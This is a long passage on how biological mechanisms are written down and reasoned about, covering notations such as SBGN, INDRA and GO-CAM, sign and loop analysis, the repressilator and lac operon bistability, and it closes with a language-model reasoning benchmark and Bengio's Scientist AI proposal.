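In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik (2002) blamed his field's lack of progress partly on the way biologists draw and write. He imagined biologists trying to repair an old transistor radio, knowing only that it should play music. They would buy many identical working radios, sort the components by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. Someone would find that the music stops without a certain long metal object and name it the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory would find a graphite object that some radios need instead, and the two groups would argue about which mattered more.

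Eventually the biologists would have a catalogue of every component and connection. They could use it to find and replace a part that had visibly burnt out, but not to fix several components that were out of tune, because a component's tuning doesn't show in its appearance or connections.

Lazebnik was nearly certain that an engineer could repair the radio, and he attributed the difference to language. Engineers draw circuits by fixed rules, so everyone with the training reads a diagram the same way. They also write down the quantities that matter, such as the capacitance of each capacitor. He complained that biologists put a favourite protein in the middle of the page and connect it to everything else with two-way arrows.

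The analogy is not entirely fair, because engineers designed a radio's components to behave predictably in any circuit, whereas a protein may behave differently from one cell to the next. Lazebnik answered those who think cells are too complex for engineering methods by arguing that an approach that fails on a simple system is unlikely to succeed on a complex one. This is a good reason to distrust informal methods, though it doesn't show that formal ones will work.

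Diagrams are still useful despite his complaint. Bechtel and Abrahamsen observe that biologists often read a paper's abstract and then go straight to its figures, because a diagram, unlike a paragraph, keeps many interactions in view at once. Christian de Duve recalled that he had recently happened to read some diagrams of clumping cell particles, and that they led him to suspect that an enzyme he was studying was attached to a structure inside the cell. That structure turned out to be the lysosome.

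Lazebnik wanted a language that was standard and quantitative. He thought that several of the notations proposed by 2002 had limited value because they weren't quantitative, and that others, designed with modeling in mind, were too new for anyone to know whether they were easy to use. But a standard notation helps someone check a theory even without numbers, because she has to know what an arrow means before she can ask whether it has the right strength.

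### One claim in six forms

Ordinary prose can carry as much detail as its author wants. Here is a fuller version of the claim about MEK and ERK:

> In a human cell exposed to a growth factor, the kinase RAF attaches phosphates to MEK1. MEK1 then attaches phosphates to ERK1 at threonine 202 and tyrosine 204. ERK1 with both phosphates acts on its targets far faster than ERK1 with neither.

This version names particular proteins, whereas "MEK" and "ERK" each cover two (MEK1 and MEK2, for example). It also makes clear that ERK's activity changes, not its amount. A biologist who measured only the total quantity of ERK a few minutes after adding the growth factor would see almost no change and might wrongly conclude that the claim was false. But authors writing in prose can leave these details out, and contradictions are hard to find among several hundred paragraphs by different authors.

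An arrow diagram reduces the claim to

MEK → ERK

Arrows are useful because they can be chained. If RAF → MEK is added on the left, a reader can see the whole route at a glance. But biologists use the same arrow to mean "phosphorylates", "turns into", "moves to" and "raises the amount of", sometimes in a single figure.

Systems Biology Graphical Notation (SBGN), which Nicolas Le Novère and colleagues published in 2009, gives each of these relations its own symbol. In Process Description, the most detailed of its three diagram languages, ERK appears twice, once without phosphates and once with a small label on its border for each phosphate. A line runs from the first ERK to the second through a small square, which stands for the process. Another line runs from MEK to the square and ends in a circle, which means that MEK catalyses the process. A border around the whole diagram shows where in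 the cell the process takes place.

SBGN also has symbols for what is unknown or left out. A square containing a question mark stands for a process that may not exist, and a square with two slashes stands for a series of steps that the author has omitted. A line ending in a diamond means "modulates" and stands for an effect that may go either way or whose direction nobody knows. These symbols let the reader see where a claim is vague. The picture of this one step doesn't show that doubly phosphorylated ERK is the active form. A reader learns that only if the diagram continues to the next process and shows which form of ERK catalyses it.

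INDRA, a system that Benjamin Gyori, John Bachman and colleagues described in 2017, collects claims from databases and from software that reads papers, and stores them as statements of fixed types. The three-word claim becomes

`Activation(MEK(), ERK())`

and the more specific claim about one of the two sites becomes

`Phosphorylation(MEK(), ERK(), T, 202)`

INDRA has a different type, `IncreaseAmount`, for the claim that a cell makes more of a protein, so an author can't leave the choice between amount and activity open by accident. Another type records which form of a protein is active. Each statement can include the sentence and paper it came from, so a reader can check whether the software misread the source. It can also include the species and cell type, but many sentences in papers don't mention them, which leaves those fields empty.

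The Gene Ontology is a shared vocabulary for what genes' products do, and GO-CAM is its format for linking those activities into causal models. The arrows in GO-CAM join activities, not proteins. One entry would be "MAP kinase kinase activity", enabled by MEK1, occurring in the cytosol (the fluid part of the cell), as part of the ERK cascade. A second would be "MAP kinase activity", enabled by ERK1. A curator joins the two with a relation from a fixed list, which separates direct from indirect regulation, and attaches evidence to each assertion. GO-CAM models don't usually record which amino acids receive the phosphates, so they contain less detail than SBGN about how a step works, but they contain more about its location and the larger process it is part of.

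In a causal graph the claim looks like the arrow diagram again:

MEK activity → ERK activity

In a causal graph, an arrow from MEK to ERK means that changing MEK activity from outside can change ERK activity directly. "Direct" means only that no other variable in the graph lies between the two, so adding a variable can turn a direct effect into an indirect one. The main thing a causal graph adds is a meaning for missing arrows. If a graph contains RAF → MEK → ERK and no arrow from RAF to ERK, its author is claiming that RAF affects ERK only through MEK. Changing RAF should then make no difference to ERK if an experimenter holds MEK's activity fixed. In most pathway diagrams, a missing arrow could equally mean that nobody has looked for an effect. The usual kind of causal graph can't contain loops, however, and active ERK inhibits RAF. To include that feedback, an author has to use separate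 variables for RAF and ERK at successive times.

| Form | Direct or indirect? | Amount or activity? | Which cell and condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "MEK activates ERK" | Open | Probably activity | Open |
| Arrow diagram | Open | Open | Open |
| SBGN Process Description | Direct, if drawn as catalysis | Separate symbols for changing a protein and making more of it | Part of the cell; the rest only in notes |
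| INDRA statement | Open unless the evidence entry specifies it | Separate statement types | Optional fields |
| GO-CAM model | Fixed by the relation chosen | Activity | Part of the cell; cell type optional |
| Causal graph | Relative to the variables included | Fixed by how the author defines each variable | Open unless the author states it |

No single form covers every question, and the column for cells and conditions is the weakest. This is serious because a mechanism may work only in particular surroundings. Bechtel and Abrahamsen give the example of yeast, which ferments only when it has glucose and the molecule ADP and has no oxygen. If a correct account of fermentation left out these conditions, someone could test it in well-aired yeast and reject it.

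### Evidence for each step

Reactome, a free database of human pathways, shows how a record can include its own evidence. Its basic unit is the reaction. For the step from MEK to ERK, the inputs are ERK and ATP, the outputs are ADP and ERK with phosphates attached, and active MEK is the catalyst. Reactome treats ERK with and without phosphates as separate entities. Curators write the reactions with the help of specialists, and other specialists review them.

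Reactome's curators attach papers to the reactions they support, not only to the pathway as a whole. This matters because much of the research behind human pathways used proteins from rats, mice or other animals. In those cases, curators record the reaction in the animal, with its papers, and mark the human reaction as inferred from it. Readers can then see that the human reaction may never have been observed in human cells. Curators can also mark a step as a "black box" event when its details are unknown or left out.

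A citation helps a reader find the experiment, but it doesn't show how strong the experiment was, or whether the evidence for neighbouring steps came from the same kind of cell. Reactome's pathways also mostly describe a generic human cell, so a step may have excellent evidence and still not occur in a neuron, if neurons don't make one of the proteins involved.

### When there are too many states to write down

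Writing each form of a protein separately works for a small pathway. ERK1's two sites give only four forms. But each additional site doubles the number, so a protein with 10 sites that can each be on or off has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 forms. Any of the 10 sites can switch in each form, which makes 10,240 one-way reactions. That is too many to draw or read in SBGN's Process Description, and binding to other molecules would add more forms and reactions.

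Rule-based languages avoid the need to list every reaction. In Kappa, developed by Vincent Danos, Walter Fontana and colleagues, each rule mentions only the features that a reaction depends on. A rule might state that "site 3 can gain a phosphate" without mentioning the other nine sites. If the sites are independent, 10 rules for gaining a phosphate and 10 for losing one replace all 10,240 reactions. The BioNetGen language works in much the same way.

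The saving depends on the sites being independent. If site 3 can gain a phosphate only when site 2 already has one, the rule for site 3 just has to mention site 2. But if the rate at every site depended on the state of all the others, an author would need as many rules as reactions, and no notation would shorten the description. An author who leaves a site out of a rule is therefore claiming that the site doesn't affect that reaction, which may be false.

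Each rule in a Kappa model is legible, and a reader can compare it with an experiment. She leaves it to a computer to work out what the rules jointly imply. Even if she can follow every rule, she may not be able to foresee what 20 or 200 of them will do together.

### How much detail belongs

A rule in Kappa is useful because it leaves details out. Philosophers have argued about whether omitting details can make a mechanistic explanation better or is at best a convenience.

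Levy and Bechtel (2013), in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms*, defend leaving out detail, arguing that biologists sometimes explain what a mechanism does by its pattern of causal connections alone. Their example is network motifs, small patterns that recur in the wiring of cells. In one motif, protein X switches on protein Y, and a gene Z needs both X and Y to be active. When X becomes active, Z switches on only after enough Y has built up, but when X becomes inactive, Z switches off at once. Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon found this behaviour in 2003 in the genes that *E. coli* uses to digest the sugar arabinose. To explain the delay, we need to know how X, Y and Z are connected, and roughly that Y takes time to accumulate, but not the chemistry by which each protein binds DNA.

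Craver and David Kaplan both deny the view critics attributed to them, that a model explains better the more details it contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their requirement as much weaker, that an explanation of how something works must include some details of the mechanism. Its *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* add that Craver points to his own 2006 remark about how unwieldy an ideally complete description would be. They also raise the question of what makes such a description "ideal" if nobody should want it. *Mechanistic Abstraction* (2016) offers one answer, that even an ideally complete explanation leaves things out. If the phenomenon is general, details that vary from one instance to the next are not part of what produces it.

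Craver does insist on relevance. He says that the question determines which facts are relevant, but that once somebody has asked it, their relevance is an objective matter. For example, an account of whether a drug that blocks MEK will lower ERK activity can leave out KSR, a protein that holds RAF, MEK and ERK close together. But KSR is the main part of the answer to why giving a cell a lot of extra KSR can weaken the signal, because when there are too many copies, the three kinases end up on different ones.

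Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, objects that mechanists appeal to the relevant parts but give no rule for identifying them. She asks why a nerve cell releases signalling molecules when such molecules reach it. The textbook answer describes receptors, ion channels and the flow of sodium. She then constructs three answers that are true and describe organized parts but explain the release badly. One cites a membrane vibration that always accompanies the signal but has no effect on it. Another describes the cell atom by atom. The most troublesome one divides the cell into four equal lengths and describes how a change in the first quarter alters the second, and so on until the fourth releases the molecules.

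Franklin-Hall argues that quarter-neurons pass all of Craver's tests for a genuine part. Scientists can detect their properties with different instruments and manipulate them to affect other things. They exist in healthy cells, and the properties that matter for passing on the signal are as stable as the behaviour of the whole cell. They also pass Craver's more elaborate test, that changing the part should change what the whole does and activating the whole should change the part. If mechanists say that the right parts are the ones biologists accept, she replies, they are only reporting what biologists do and not explaining why it is right.

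A mechanist might answer that the textbook account lets us predict more. It implies that blocking sodium channels with a drug will silence the cell, whereas the account in quarters implies nothing about such a drug. Craver claims this kind of advantage for explanations over mere descriptions of input and output. But Franklin-Hall replies that if breaking a system into parts makes an explanation better, breaking those parts into atoms should make it better still, which mechanists don't want to accept.

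I think her criticism succeeds against the philosophical theory and does less damage to the practice of writing mechanisms down.

A written record usually needs to include a detail only if changing it, under the conditions the record covers, would change the answer to the question. This rule excludes the membrane's vibration and most facts about atoms. It excludes the quarters only because biologists also want to know what drugs and mutations do, and those act on molecules. So the choice of parts depends partly on what people can alter and want to find out.

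For familiar parts, databases already establish what counts as a part, since they assign identifiers to proteins but not to quarters of neurons. An AI that proposed a new kind of part would have no identifier to cite, so it would need to describe how to recognize the part, how to alter it, and what readers could predict with it that they couldn't predict from the parts they already know.

### The fields of a checkable record

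Existing standards cover some of what a record needs. MIRIAM, a 2005 standard for biochemical models, asks modellers to link each part to a database entry and to cite the publication that describes the model. A record that someone else could check would need more fields than that, and for the step from MEK to ERK they might read as follows:

- The phenomenon, with a comparison: ERK activity rises within minutes of adding a growth factor, compared with untreated cells.
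- The parts, with database identifiers and the form each is in: MEK1 with phosphates from RAF; ERK1 without phosphates.
- The activity, as a specific verb: MEK1 attaches phosphates to ERK1 at threonine 202 and tyrosine 204.
- What changes, and in which direction: the activity of ERK1 goes up, and its total amount stays about the same.
- Whether the effect is direct: yes, MEK1 acts on ERK1 itself.
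- Place and order: in the cytosol, after RAF has acted on MEK1.
- Conditions: the species, the type of cell and the growth factor, along with any conditions in which the step is known to fail.
- Evidence for this step: the papers, the kind of experiment, the species it used, and whether anyone inferred the human step from another animal.
- Status: how-possibly, how-plausibly or how-actually.
- Omissions, sorted by reason: details nobody knows, details the author knows but left out, and details the author claims make no difference.
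- A result that would count against the step: purified, active MEK1 fails to phosphorylate a mutant ERK1 that has no kinase activity of its own.

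## What a diagram predicts without numbers

The causal graph of the *lac* operon is a qualitative model, meaning that it has parts, links and directions of effect but no numerical values. A reader can work out a good deal from it by hand. For questions that depend on how strong the links are, she needs a parameterized model, which adds equations and numbers to the same description.

### Following the signs

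Mark an arrow with a plus if more of the first variable means more of the second, and with a minus if it means less. Multiplying the signs along a path gives the direction of the whole effect. For lactose, the path was

lactose → allolactose ⊣ active repressor ⊣ enzyme production

The signs on the path from lactose to the enzyme are plus, minus and minus, which multiply to plus, so more lactose should mean more enzyme. The path from glucose has a single minus, so more glucose should mean less enzyme. Both predictions hold whatever the strengths of the links, provided the arrows are right and no other path has the opposite effect.

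The ecologist Richard Levins turned this kind of reasoning into a method, loop analysis, in the 1970s. Ecologists often know which species eats which without knowing how fast, so they have signs and few numbers. His method also handles feedback, which can overturn a conclusion drawn from a single path. Suppose foxes live only on rabbits:

growth of rabbits = rabbits × (r − p × foxes)

growth of foxes = foxes × (q × rabbits − m)

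Better grass raises r, the rate at which rabbits multiply when there are no foxes. The populations balance only when both brackets equal zero, which puts rabbits at m/q and foxes at r/p. Better grass therefore supports more foxes but doesn't move the balance point for rabbits, even though the arrow from grass to rabbits is positive. Levins's method gives this result from the signs alone, because the foxes in this model don't limit their own growth. The sign of a path gives the direction of the initial push, but finding where the system settles means looking at the loops as well.

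### Two paths that disagree

Signs also don't determine the net effect when two paths between the same variables have opposite signs. In the simplest case, X raises Z directly but also raises Y, which lowers Z. Biologists call this an incoherent feed-forward loop. In a coherent one, both paths have the same sign. The two kinds together make up about 30 percent of three-gene interactions in gene circuits, according to *Nonlinear delay differential equations and their application to modeling biological network motifs*.

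Let Y = kX, where k is the strength of the link from X to Y, and let Z = X/(1 + Y²). Then

Z = X/(1 + k²X²)

When X doubles from 1 to 2, Z rises from 0.8 to 1.0 if k = 0.5, but falls from 0.20 to 0.12 if k = 2. The arrows and their signs are the same in both cases. In general, Z rises with X until X reaches 1/k and then falls, so predicting the direction of change requires some idea of k.

A reader who knows only that Y builds up slowly can still predict that Z will rise and then fall when X doubles. Z doubles at first because Y hasn't changed yet, then drops back as Y builds up. This happens for any k, which only determines whether Z ends up above or below where it started.

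*E. coli* has a natural loop of this kind in its genes for digesting galactose, another sugar. *Statistical model comparison applied to common network motifs* describes how CAP (the activator from the *lac* operon, also called CRP) switches on both these genes and one of their repressors, GalS. If X is cyclic AMP, which activates CAP, the genes' output should rise and then fall as cyclic AMP increases. *Trade-offs and Noise Tolerance in Signal Detection by Genetic Circuits* discusses measurements that show such a peak.

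Engineered yeast cells show that the peak isn't guaranteed. *Rewiring MAP kinases in Saccharomyces cerevisiae to regulate novel targets through ubiquitination* describes two incoherent loops built to respond to a mating hormone. In the loop where one kinase both activated and inhibited the same protein, inhibition outweighed activation at every dose and the response disappeared. In the other loop, which was slightly more complex, the output rose until the hormone reached about 1 micromolar and then fell.

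### Parts that are either on or off

A Boolean model replaces signs with rules. Each part is on or off, and a rule determines its next state from the current states of the parts that act on it. For the operon, the rule might be that the genes are on if lactose is present and glucose is absent. Unlike the signs, this rule specifies what happens when both sugars are present.

Suppose genes A and B repress each other, so that each is on only if the other is off. If A is on and B is off, nothing changes, and the reverse is just as stable. If both start off and the modeller updates them together, both switch on, then both switch off, and the cycle repeats forever. But real genes don't all change at the same moment. If the modeller updates one gene at a time, whichever goes first switches on and keeps the other off. *A method for the generation of standardized qualitative dynamical systems* warns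 that updating everything together can give spurious results.

In a fruit fly embryo, a group of genes maintains a pattern of stripes that marks out the body's segments. In 2003, Réka Albert and Hans Othmer built a Boolean model of these genes that used no reaction rates. They gave each gene's RNA and protein in each cell the value on or off, and wrote rules for how these affect one another within a cell and between neighbouring cells. When they started the model from the pattern in the early embryo, it settled into the normal stripes. It also reproduced the patterns in several mutants and in embryos that make too much of one of the proteins.

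Boolean models work well when parts behave roughly like switches and the question is which stable pattern results. But their rules can contain assumptions about strength that are easy to miss. For the incoherent loop, a natural rule is that Z is on if X is on and Y is off. The model in *Modeling gene regulatory network motifs using statecharts* behaves this way, with Z coming on for one time step after X does and then going off. Using this rule means assuming that Y's effect overrides X's, which amounts to choosing a large k.

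### What loops make possible

A loop is a chain of arrows that returns to its starting point, and its sign is the product of the signs along it. Two genes that repress each other form a positive loop, because two minuses make a plus. More A means less B, which means more A. Three genes in a ring, each repressing the next, form a negative loop.

Around 1980 the biologist René Thomas proposed two rules. A system can have several stable states only if its diagram contains a positive loop, and it can keep oscillating only if its diagram contains a negative one. Neither loop guarantees the corresponding behaviour.

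Soulé (2003), in *Graphic requirements for multistationarity*, proved the rule about positive loops for systems of differential equations. In a steady state, no concentration is changing. If there are two steady states, then two different sets of concentrations give the same rates of change, so the function from concentrations to rates isn't one-to-one. Soulé used a theorem from economics about when such functions are one-to-one to show that without a positive loop there can be at most one steady state of the ordinary kind. An arrow's sign may change with the concentrations, so the loop needs to be positive only at some concentrations. *Integrative Modelling of the Influence of MAPK Network on Cancer Cell Fate* reports that Remy and colleagues proved both of Thomas's rules for Boolean models that update one part at a time.

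Thomas's rules are useful for finding mistakes in a diagram. Soulé suggests in *Mathematical approaches to differentiation and gene regulation* that geneticists who know a system's cells can settle into different types should look for a positive loop among its genes. The causal graph of the operon contains no loops. If the operon can be stably on or stably off in the same bacteria and the same medium, the graph must be missing a positive loop.

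In a large network, though, the rules exclude very little. *A model of the regulatory network* describes a network that controls cell division and development in a worm and contains 60 positive and 51 negative loops. Many of these loops may have no effect, because other parts of the network hold one of their members fixed. *Diversity and Plasticity of Th Cell Types Predicted from Regulatory Network Modelling*, which treats each type of T helper cell as a stable state of a network, notes that usually only a tiny fraction of the loops in large networks have the effect their sign suggests.

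In a chemical network, a reversible reaction counts as a positive loop even without any regulation. If A can turn into B and back again, more A means more B and more B means more A. *Graphical Requirements for Multistationarity in Reaction Networks and their Verification in BioModels* (2018) therefore tests a stricter rule on a public collection of models. Among other things, the rule requires that the loop not consist of a reaction and its reverse.

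### Three genes in a ring

A ring of three repressors satisfies Thomas's rule for oscillation. Whether it does oscillate depends on numbers, and this case is simple enough to work out by hand. Let x be the level of one protein and y the level of the protein that represses its gene:

dx/dt = a/(1 + y³) − x

Here a is the highest rate at which the gene can make the protein, and the last term is the protein's decay. All three genes follow the same equation. At the steady state their proteins have the same level, so x = a/(1 + x³), or x + x⁴ = a. The slope of the production curve at that point, ignoring its minus sign, is

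s = 3x³/(1 + x³)

This slope measures how strongly a small change in a repressor changes production. Let u be a protein's small distance from its steady level and v the same distance for its repressor. Then

du/dt = −sv − u

If all three proteins are too high by the same amount, repression and decay both push them down and the disturbance dies away. The only other kind of disturbance is a wave, in which the proteins rise and fall in turn, a third of a cycle (120°) apart. Repression inverts the repressor's wave, which shifts it by another 180°, so the push on each gene is 60° out of step with that gene's own wave. The part of the push that is in step has strength s × cos 60°, or s/2, and makes the wave larger. Decay makes the wave smaller with strength 1, so the wave grows if s is greater than 2.

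For s to exceed 2, x³ must exceed 2, which requires a to exceed about 3.78. If a = 3, the steady level is about 1.16 and the slope about 1.84, so disturbances fade and the ring settles. If a = 10, the steady level is about 1.70 and the slope about 2.49, so the ring oscillates. The oscillations can't grow forever, because production never exceeds a. *Degradation rate uniformity determines success of oscillations in repressive feedback regulatory networks* (Page and Perez-Carrasco, 2018) shows that rings like this end up in a repeating cycle rather than behaving chaotically.

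They also cover rings whose genes differ. If the proteins decay at the same rate, the product of the three slopes must exceed 8, which is 2 × 2 × 2. Unequal decay makes oscillation harder. If one protein decays ten times more slowly than the other two, the product must exceed about 24. With an exponent of 3, the product is always below 27, so this ring can oscillate only if the product is between about 24 and 27. With an exponent of 2 or less, this ring can't oscillate.

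A Boolean version of the ring gives the wrong answer for a = 3. If each gene is on exactly when its repressor is off, and one gene changes at a time, the ring soon enters a cycle of six states and never leaves it. On/off rules make repression infinitely steep, so a Boolean model can't represent a ring whose repression is too gentle to keep it cycling.

Michael Elowitz and Stanislas Leibler built a ring of three repressors, including the *lac* repressor, in *E. coli* in 2000 and called it the repressilator. They began with equations to find out what to adjust, although they thought too little was known about the cell for an exact prediction. They found that the circuit would work best with strong promoters, tight and steep repression, and proteins that decay about as fast as their RNA. So they used strong promoters that the repressors could shut off tightly, and tagged the proteins so that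 the cell would destroy them sooner.

At least 40 percent of the cells oscillated, with a period of about 160 minutes. The cells divided every 50 to 70 minutes, so they passed the state of the clock on to their descendants. The timing was irregular, and sister cells drifted out of phase. *Epistemic artifacts and the modal dimension of modeling* describes the repressilator as a proof of concept, since nobody had directly confirmed that living cells could run on this kind of feedback. The diagram suggested that oscillation was possible, and Elowitz and Leibler needed only rough numbers to work out which parts to change.

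Rings with an even number of repressors have no negative loop, so they should behave as switches. But Strelkowa and Barahona (2010), in *Switchable genetic oscillator operating in quasi-stable mode*, found in simulations that waves can travel around such rings for a long time before dying out. Thomas's rules describe a system's long-term behavior, which an experiment may be too short to show.

### The all-or-none response of the *lac* operon

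The operon's missing loop is the feedback through the permease, which lets in the inducer. Novick and Weiner (1957), in *Enzyme Induction as an All-or-None Phenomenon*, studied this loop with TMG, a molecule that switches on the genes as lactose does but that the cell can't digest. They identified a "maintenance concentration" of TMG. *Transcriptional Infidelity Promotes Heritable Phenotypic Change in a Bistable Gene Network* explains that at this level, cells that already have permease take in enough TMG to stay on, while cells without it stay off. Biologists call a system with two stable states bistable. *Direct measurements of IPTG enable analysis of the induction behavior* reports that mutants lacking the permease aren't bistable, as we should expect if the loop is responsible for bistability.

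In *Multistability in the lactose utilization network of Escherichia coli* (2004), Ozbudak, Thattai and colleagues measured the two states in single cells. They added a gene for a green fluorescent protein that switches on together with the operon. Without glucose, cells that were initially off needed more than 30 micromolar TMG to switch on, but cells that were initially on didn't switch off until TMG fell below 3 micromolar. Between those limits, a cell's state depended on its history. Cells that were on glowed over a hundred times more brightly than cells that were off, and no cell stayed in between. An average over the whole population would have looked like a smooth rise.

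They then changed the behaviour without changing the diagram. Their mathematical model contained a repression factor, ρ, the ratio of the operon's output with every repressor disabled to its output with every repressor active. This ratio was about 170 in normal cells, and they predicted that the response would become gradual if it fell below 9.

We can recover the figure of 9 with a short calculation. Suppose that disabling a repressor takes two inducer molecules, and let x be the amount of inducer in the cell, in suitable units. The operon's output, as a fraction of its maximum, is then

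(1 + x²)/(ρ + x²)

Since permease brings in the inducer, x is proportional to this output. Two stable states are possible only if, at some level of x, a 1 percent rise in x raises the output by more than 1 percent. The output rises by at most 2(√ρ − 1)/(√ρ + 1) percent, which exceeds 1 when ρ is greater than 9.

To lower ρ, Ozbudak and colleagues gave cells extra copies of the *lac* promoter, which soaked up some of the repressor.

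| Extra promoters per cell | ρ | Largest rise in output for 1% more inducer (calculated) | Observed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 170 | 1.7% | All-or-none |
| About 4 | 50 | 1.5% | All-or-none |
| About 25 | 5 | 0.8% | Gradual |

This is strong evidence for the model, because the researchers predicted where the behaviour would change and then intervened to change ρ. A reader with only the signs would have known that two stable states were possible in all three kinds of cell.

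Most of this evidence comes from TMG, and lactose itself may behave differently. In the model in *Bistability of the lac operon during growth of Escherichia coli on lactose* (2007), two stable states are almost impossible when cells grow on lactose alone, despite strong positive feedback, because more enzyme makes the cells grow faster and faster growth dilutes the enzyme. *Tunable recombinant protein expression in E. coli* cites conflicting experiments, in which one group saw a gradual response to lactose and another saw two states at similar concentrations in a different strain.

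Growth also matters when biologists use TMG, though drawings of the operon don't usually show growth rate. *Growth rate controls the sensitivity of gene regulatory circuits* uses theory and single-cell experiments to argue that, at the same inducer level, the same circuit can have two stable states in growing cells but only the on state in cells that have nearly stopped growing.

### Mechanism and simulation together

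Bechtel and Abrahamsen argue that when a mechanism contains feedback loops like these and its parts respond nonlinearly, biologists need experiments to identify the parts and a simulation to show what the parts do together. They call this combination dynamic mechanistic explanation.

Their main example is the daily clock in living cells. In 1990 Paul Hardin, Jeffrey Hall and Michael Rosbash proposed that a fruit fly gene called *period* makes a protein that eventually shuts off the gene. The protein then decays, and the gene starts again. We can imagine this cycle continuing, but we can also imagine each swing being smaller than the last until the protein level stops changing. In 1995 Albert Goldbeter wrote equations for the loop and showed that the cycle could continue under plausible conditions.

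Brian Goodwin's model from the 1960s, which has a similar loop, shows why imagination isn't enough. In it, a gene makes RNA, the RNA makes an enzyme, and the enzyme makes a product that represses the gene. *In vitro reconstitution of biological oscillators* notes that the model oscillates only if the exponent in the repression term is greater than 8, which may be unrealistically steep. The condition from the ring of three genes explains this number when all three substances decay at the same rate. Only the repression is steep in Goodwin's loop, and the other two links pass changes on in proportion, so the repression has to supply the whole factor of 8. A biologist who learns this has a reason to look for extra steps or another source of steepness.

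A failed simulation can show that a diagram is incomplete. Before Albert and Othmer's Boolean model, George von Dassow and colleagues had written differential equations for the fruit fly's stripes, with almost 50 unknown numbers. Their first version of the network didn't produce the stripes with any values they tried. After they added two links, about one random set of values in 200 worked, which is a lot for a model with that many unknowns. A reader following the first version's arrows would have had trouble noticing that it couldn't work.

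Simulating a diagram requires numbers, and biologists have rarely measured all of them. A modeller with 50 adjustable values may be able to make a wrong diagram fit the data. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations fitted the nerve impulse before anyone knew what several of their terms stood for. I think these problems limit what a good fit can show but don't weaken the case for simulating. Von Dassow and colleagues avoided tuning by trying values at random, and Ozbudak and colleagues made a prediction about cells they hadn't built yet, then tested it.

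### How well language models reason about mechanisms

An AI that writes a mechanism may also have to work out what follows from it. *MechReasoner* (Gusicuma and Freitas, 2026) tested nine language models on this. Its 18 mechanisms are physical devices with electrical, thermal and moving parts, so the scores are only indirect evidence about biology, although the reasoning is similar. Each quantity has a coarse value such as negative, zero or positive, and each law limits which combinations can occur. A simulator lists every state and change the laws allow, and this list determines the correct answers to 1,120 questions.

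The strongest model Gusicuma and Freitas tested, GPT-5.5, answered 60.9 percent of the questions correctly. The next best, o3, managed 32.2 percent, and the other seven scored below 17 percent. GPT-5.5's score fell from 76.1 percent on the least complex quarter of the questions to 38.0 percent on the most complex quarter. The drop remained after they adjusted for the length of the questions and answers, though they describe that analysis as exploratory.

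GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 79.7 percent, when deciding whether a device could be in a given state, and lowest, at 23.1 percent, when deciding whether an effect must follow in every case that the laws allow. The same distinction applies to the incoherent feed-forward loop, whose diagram allows Z to rise when X doubles but doesn't require it. A model that confuses what may happen with what must happen will present a guess about strengths as if it followed from the arrows.

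The scoring was strict, because a single wrong label made the whole answer wrong. But even when Gusicuma and Freitas counted labels separately, GPT-5.5 got only 65.6 percent right on the questions about what must follow, and giving the same label every time would have scored 50 percent. Some of the errors may come from poor bookkeeping and not from a misunderstanding of the mechanism, since one of these questions involved 3,888 possible changes. The models also had to work without tools. (MechHypoBench, a separate benchmark, measures the gap between qualitative and parameterized descriptions.)

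Gusicuma and Freitas also wrote an ordinary program that read the same questions and applied the laws mechanically. It answered all 1,120 correctly. It uses the same rules as the simulator that produced the answers, so its perfect score doesn't prove those answers are right, but it does show that the questions contained all the information needed. An AI that proposes a mechanism could therefore write down the parts, signs and rules, and let a program like this derive what may follow and what must. A biologist could then check the mechanism without trusting the AI's reasoning about its consequences.

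## What the Scientist AI proposal requires of its theories

Before a program can derive the consequences of a mechanism, someone or something must propose the mechanism. In Yoshua Bengio and colleagues' design, the Scientist AI does this. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole system, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines its central component mathematically. The theories are causal models, which the AI may express in natural language, mathematics or code. Neither paper requires a theory to be a compact equation, though shorter theories start with more weight.

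The discovery of MEK can illustrate each stage of the design. In 1991 biochemists were still choosing between two accounts of how ERK's activator works. Either the activator attached phosphates to ERK (we can call this the kinase theory), or it made ERK attach them to itself faster (the self-phosphorylation theory).

### Facts and claims

The first stage, which the 2026 paper calls contextualization, sorts the training data into two kinds of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source made a statement, along with where and when. Most ordinary text falls into the second category. If an article from 1991 claimed that the activator speeds up ERK's self-phosphorylation, the record would be that these authors made that claim in that journal in 1991. The record is true even if the claim is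 false, so the claim's truth is a separate, unobserved variable whose probability the AI has to estimate.

It isn't settled whether scientific claims should count as facts or as communication acts. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) put even the claims in scientific papers among the communication acts. But LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain account from the nonprofit Bengio founded to pursue the idea, gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement. The choice matters a lot in biology, because people inferred almost every arrow in a pathway database from measurements. If the arrows were entered as facts, the AI would treat the database's mistakes as certain, and no later evidence could correct them. If they were entered as claims, the AI would have to work out the pathways again from the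 measurements and from how reliable each source had been. That is much harder, but a system meant to find errors in theories probably has to do it.

### Weighing causal models

The variables in the 2026 paper are statements that are either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". Quantities can be included as thresholds, for example "the concentration of TMG in this dish is above 30 micromolar at noon". A causal model gives each variable some direct causes, called its parents, and a rule that fixes its value:

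v = f(parents of v, random noise)

Bengio and colleagues call the rule relating a variable to its parents an equation, but for true-or-false variables it can be as simple as "ERK gains phosphates if active MEK and ATP are present". A parent can't come later in time than its child, so feedback, such as the *lac* operon's loop through the permease, has to be spread over successive times.

The formal definition requires less than biologists ask of a mechanism. The causal graph of the operon left out the operator, and the definition doesn't require a Scientist AI to include it, because a single arrow from lactose to enzyme production, with a rule attached, is already a causal model. An AI would have a reason to add the variable "the repressor is bound to the operator" only if the shorter model predicted some of the data badly, such as the behaviour of cells with a damaged operator.

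The AI doesn't settle on one model. It spreads its belief over many of them by Bayes' rule, under which the weight of a theory after seeing the data is proportional to

2^(−length of the theory in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

The first factor is the prior, which halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down, and the second is the likelihood. In 1991, the kinase theory and the self-phosphorylation theory were about equally long and fitted the known results about equally well, so each might have had a weight near one half.

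### Probabilities and reasons

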